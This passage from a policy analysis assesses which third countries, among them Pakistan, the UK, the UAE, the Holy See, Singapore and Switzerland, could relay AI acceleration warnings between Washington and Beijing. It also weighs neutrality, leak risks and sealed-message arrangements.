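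Switzerland is due to host the next global AI summit in 2027, and its officials could use the occasion to ask both governments whether they want a backup line for messages about AI. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026), written by the head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a larger role for other countries through a proposed global compact on extreme AI risks, with shared definitions and minimum safeguards. Many governments would have to negotiate that compact, while only three would need to cooperate to pass a message through an intermediary.

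### Pakistan

Pakistan is the only one of these candidates known to have carried messages between the American and Chinese leaders during a breakdown in relations, although that was more than fifty years ago. It still has good access to both sides. Its army chief can call Trump, and China is by far its largest supplier of weapons. Beijing also supported Pakistan's mediation in the Iran war.

Kydd's model suggests that Pakistan's closeness to China could make it a more believable messenger, because Pakistan would not want China to slow its AI programme over a false American alarm. But Pakistan would struggle to tell whether the alarm was false. It has no known institute that tests the most advanced models, and American companies would be reluctant to open their records to experts from a country so dependent on Chinese arms.

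Pakistan's record of discretion is also uneven. In 1970 Yahya told the American ambassador more than he should have, and in 2026 Pakistan's prime minister published an appeal to Trump still labelled "Draft". Pakistan is therefore better suited to carrying a short message that its leaders can deliver in person, such as a request for an urgent meeting about AI, than a technical file.

### The United Kingdom

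The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before release, under agreements with their developers. Its staff already know many of the people and methods involved, so they could check an American claim about acceleration faster than anyone else on this list. They might still need special access, because testing a finished model does not show how much of a company's research AI performs.

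Britain also has its own AI dialogue with China. According to Karson and Koh, the Chinese co-chair was Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department and coordinates its work on AI. A British official would therefore know whom to call in Beijing. In 2023 Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where both China and the United States signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

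Britain is an American ally that shares intelligence with Washington and buys most of its advanced AI from American companies. Beijing would expect it to support an American warning regardless of the evidence. General Walters had the same problem in Argentina in 1982.

The alliance would be an advantage if Beijing instead wanted to tell Washington that AI was speeding up research in Chinese laboratories. American officials might suspect a trick to frighten them into relaxing chip controls, but they would listen if British experts had examined the evidence and found it sound. China would have to let those experts into its laboratories, and might refuse for fear that everything they saw would reach American intelligence.

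### The United Arab Emirates

Among the Gulf states, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has invested most heavily in AI. It has developed its own models and is building a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies. Its leaders have easy access to Trump, and China is one of its main trading partners. Emirati officials have also arranged exchanges of thousands of prisoners between Russia and Ukraine, so they have experience working with two governments that are hostile to each other.

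The UAE has already had to choose between the two powers in AI. G42, its leading AI company, cut ties with Chinese suppliers under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The AI campus in Abu Dhabi needs American chips, and Washington could delay or refuse export licences for them. China may still value the UAE as a trading partner, but would have little reason to regard it as independent on AI. Qatar has a longer record as a go-between and a smaller AI industry to protect, though it hosts an American air base.

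### The Holy See

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, is the one candidate with a detailed written proposal for mediating between the United States and China on AI. Wiaterek, in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, sets out three possible roles for it:

- The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which advises the pope, could invite leading American and Chinese scientists to a study week and publish a joint report on AI risks.
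- The academy could bring AI scientists from both countries together regularly, perhaps every six months, to exchange forecasts and safety concerns.
- Pope Leo XIV could host officials from both governments to negotiate a binding agreement.

All three involve hosting talks rather than carrying a private warning. The regular forum comes closest, because its participants would exchange forecasts, which are a large part of an acceleration warning. But Wiaterek acknowledges that the forum might not have much influence beyond academics, and that neither government has shown it would attend official talks.

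Wiaterek cites the 2014 restoration of US-Cuban relations as a precedent for such talks, and it is also a good precedent for carrying messages. Pope Francis wrote to Presidents Obama and Castro that summer, a Cuban cardinal delivered the letters by hand, and the Vatican hosted both delegations in October. The public learned nothing until December. But American and Cuban negotiators had already been meeting secretly for about a year when Francis wrote, so the Vatican helped talks that both governments wanted.

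The Holy See recognizes Taiwan and has no diplomatic relations with Beijing. It does have a working contact with China through a 2018 agreement on the appointment of bishops, and the two sides have kept the text secret. The agreement shows that they can communicate and be discreet, but the officials who handle religious affairs in Beijing are not the ones who would need to receive a warning about AI.

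The Vatican could probably reach Washington more easily than Beijing. Wiaterek quotes Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, as saying that the church is better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI. Leo is also the first American pope, which may help in Washington but could make Beijing more cautious.

The Vatican would have more trouble judging evidence without appearing to favour one side. The academy's members include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, one of the leading American-owned AI companies. The Vatican has also taken a public position on AI. In July 2026 it hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates that called for AI to be disarmed, Greminger writes. Beijing might assume that the Vatican would pass on any warning that encouraged restraint, even one it doubted.

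### How the candidates compare

The ratings below are judgements based on this record, and a government with access to secret files might rate some of the candidates differently.

| Candidate | Access to both leaderships | Technical competence | Independence from American and Chinese AI | Record of discretion | Most suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Good | Moderate | Limited; needs American chip licences | Good | Delivering and explaining a warning |
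| Switzerland | Moderate; trusted host | Moderate; little known experience of testing frontier models | Limited; uses American chips | Very good | Carrying a sealed message |
| Pakistan | Good | Weak | Limited; relies on China for arms and on foreign AI | Mixed | Arranging urgent contact |
| United Kingdom | Good in Washington; working contacts in Beijing | Very good | Weak; close American ally | Good, but shares intelligence with Washington | Checking American evidence |
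| United Arab Emirates | Good | Moderate | Weak; major AI projects need American chips | Fairly good | Hosting talks |
| Holy See | Good in Washington; narrow in Beijing | Weak in government; can call on outside scientists | Little direct dependence | Very good | Bringing scientists together |

Singapore looks like the best single choice, but sharing the work with Britain might be better. British and Singaporean experts could examine the evidence together, since both countries belong to the network of AI institutes, and Singapore could then deliver the result. The British would know more about the American laboratories, and Beijing would have somewhat more reason to listen to Singapore. However, involving a second government would make the process slower and harder to keep secret.

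### Whether middle powers can stay neutral

Singapore's chip licences are part of a wider dispute over whether a country can remain neutral when it depends on AI from the United States or China. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), that depends on how the two powers decide to compete. Middle powers will have to choose a patron if the two treat AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, but a country with enough money can buy from both if they mainly want to sell it.

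Middle powers would be in the most difficult position if Washington restricted its best models while Beijing sold slightly weaker ones cheaply, because each country would then have to guess which would matter more. In all these cases, middle powers need chips and models they do not control.

Neutrality has become harder since that article appeared. In 2026 Washington restricted foreign access to some of Anthropic's models and then extended its chip controls to Singapore and its neighbours. But Washington has not demanded that Singapore break with China, and the licences still allow a country to deal with both sides.

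Some writers think that democratic middle powers should give up neutrality. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published a plan under which countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help the United States beat China in AI in return for continued access to American systems. These countries would strengthen their position by threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington cut them off. The author admits that this threat is well outside what politicians would currently consider.

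A government that followed this plan would make a poor intermediary. Beijing would see it as an American partner, and Washington would hesitate to show its most valuable evidence to a country that was threatening to change sides. But the plan is mainly about how middle powers can avoid being dominated, and its examples do not include Singapore, Switzerland or Pakistan.

In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) thinks that Western alliances and mistrust of Beijing will lead middle powers to align with Silicon Valley first, but he still wants them to build contacts with both the United States and China through universities and non-governmental organizations. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Singapore's leaders have consistently and publicly refused to choose between the two countries. The paper quotes the view that Singapore "must trade with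 all to survive".

An intermediary needs to be able to report honestly on one claim, even if its report displeases the country that supplies its chips, but it does not need to be neutral about everything. Statements of neutrality are weak evidence that a state can do this. If Singapore once examined an American claim about AI and told both governments that the evidence was poor, Beijing would have much more reason to believe Singapore the next time it said the evidence was good.

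### The case against any third party

Karson and Koh argue for a strictly bilateral incident channel because extra parties bring competing agendas and are harder to coordinate. The same argument applies to an acceleration warning. Adding a third government increases the number of relationships to manage from one to three. Before the intermediary could start work, all three governments would have to agree on which experts could see the evidence, how long they could take and what they could say afterwards.

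Karson and Koh's recommendations are provisional and concern emergencies, where delay does more harm than it would with an acceleration warning. They also allow for more participants later.

Another advantage of direct contact is that officials who meet regularly learn how to interpret each other. MacCarthy and Schonander propose frequent meetings between technical experts from both governments to share information and research, without bargaining over concessions. If a third country handled the sensitive exchanges, its officials would gain much of that experience instead. Godek and Elmgren point to US-China talks on military safety at sea as evidence that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if it stays narrow and both find it useful.

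A third government also increases the risk of a leak. The real probabilities are unknown, but suppose each government has a 10 percent chance of leaking a warning over several months, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 19 percent with two governments, 27 percent with three and 34 percent with four. Whether either side keeps using the line could depend on secrecy. Paul Triolo told VOA that the durability of the planned incident channel would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

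The intermediary could also use the warning for its own purposes. As one of the first governments to learn that AI was about to advance much faster, it could buy chips, bargain for access to American models or warn its allies. The Forethought plan advises middle powers to take some of these steps anyway, and to invest heavily in AI companies. Sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar both invested in Anthropic in 2025, and an Emirati fund has invested in OpenAI. Even if officials kept the warning from those funds, a well-timed share purchase would look suspicious.

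### What a reserve intermediary could do

The simplest way to reduce the leak risk and the conflict of interest is to have the intermediary only deliver the message. Washington would encrypt the file and give Beijing the key by another route, so the intermediary would know that a message existed but not what was in it. Switzerland could do this well. The drawback is that an intermediary could not vouch for a warning it was unable to read.

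Sealed transport is therefore useful mainly when the direct lines are closed. Those lines are open now, but they depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen in November, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a crisis over Taiwan could end the good relations sooner.

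Beijing could also refuse to see an intermediary, but it would have less reason to do so. Ignoring the hotline shows displeasure with Washington, whereas turning away a Singaporean minister would offend Singapore. Singaporean ministers visit Beijing often enough that one more trip would attract little attention, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to admit to talking to the other.

The two governments would need to choose the intermediary while relations were still good. Karson and Koh recommend using the direct channel regularly so that officials know how it works before an emergency, and the same advice applies to an intermediary. Once or twice a year, Washington could send a harmless test file through Switzerland and ask Beijing to confirm that it arrived intact. This would require a small agreement and a few trained officials.

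No intermediary can make up for a lack of expertise at the receiving end. If governments have no agencies that can evaluate models and act on the results, support from their leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Swiss could deliver a file and still achieve nothing if nobody in Beijing had the authority to study it.

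### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Beijing has publicly favoured direct talks with Washington and a larger role for the United Nations. In May 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the two countries should work together on AI as major powers in the field, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September he called their dialogue an "important pathway" and said the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In neither statement did he say whether a third country could carry messages.

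Trump rejects UN involvement. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He might find it easier to accept a single country delivering a warning, since that country would not be regulating anything.

China is clearly willing to meet the Americans in third countries, as its trade negotiators did in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur in 2025. It has been much less willing to let outsiders help settle its own disputes, and has long insisted on dealing with its rivals in the South China Sea one at a time. In 2025 it founded an international organization for mediation in Hong Kong, but that does not mean it would accept a mediator between itself and the United States. It would probably object less to an intermediary that carried a sealed message than to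 one that judged the evidence.

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, expected the talks planned in May to cover more subjects than those in 2024. He told AFP that the two countries could share what they had learned about managing AI's effects on society, and that discussing disputes over advanced chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. His advice was about direct negotiations, but it would also count against Singapore and the UAE as intermediaries, because they could hardly discuss AI with either power without chips coming up.
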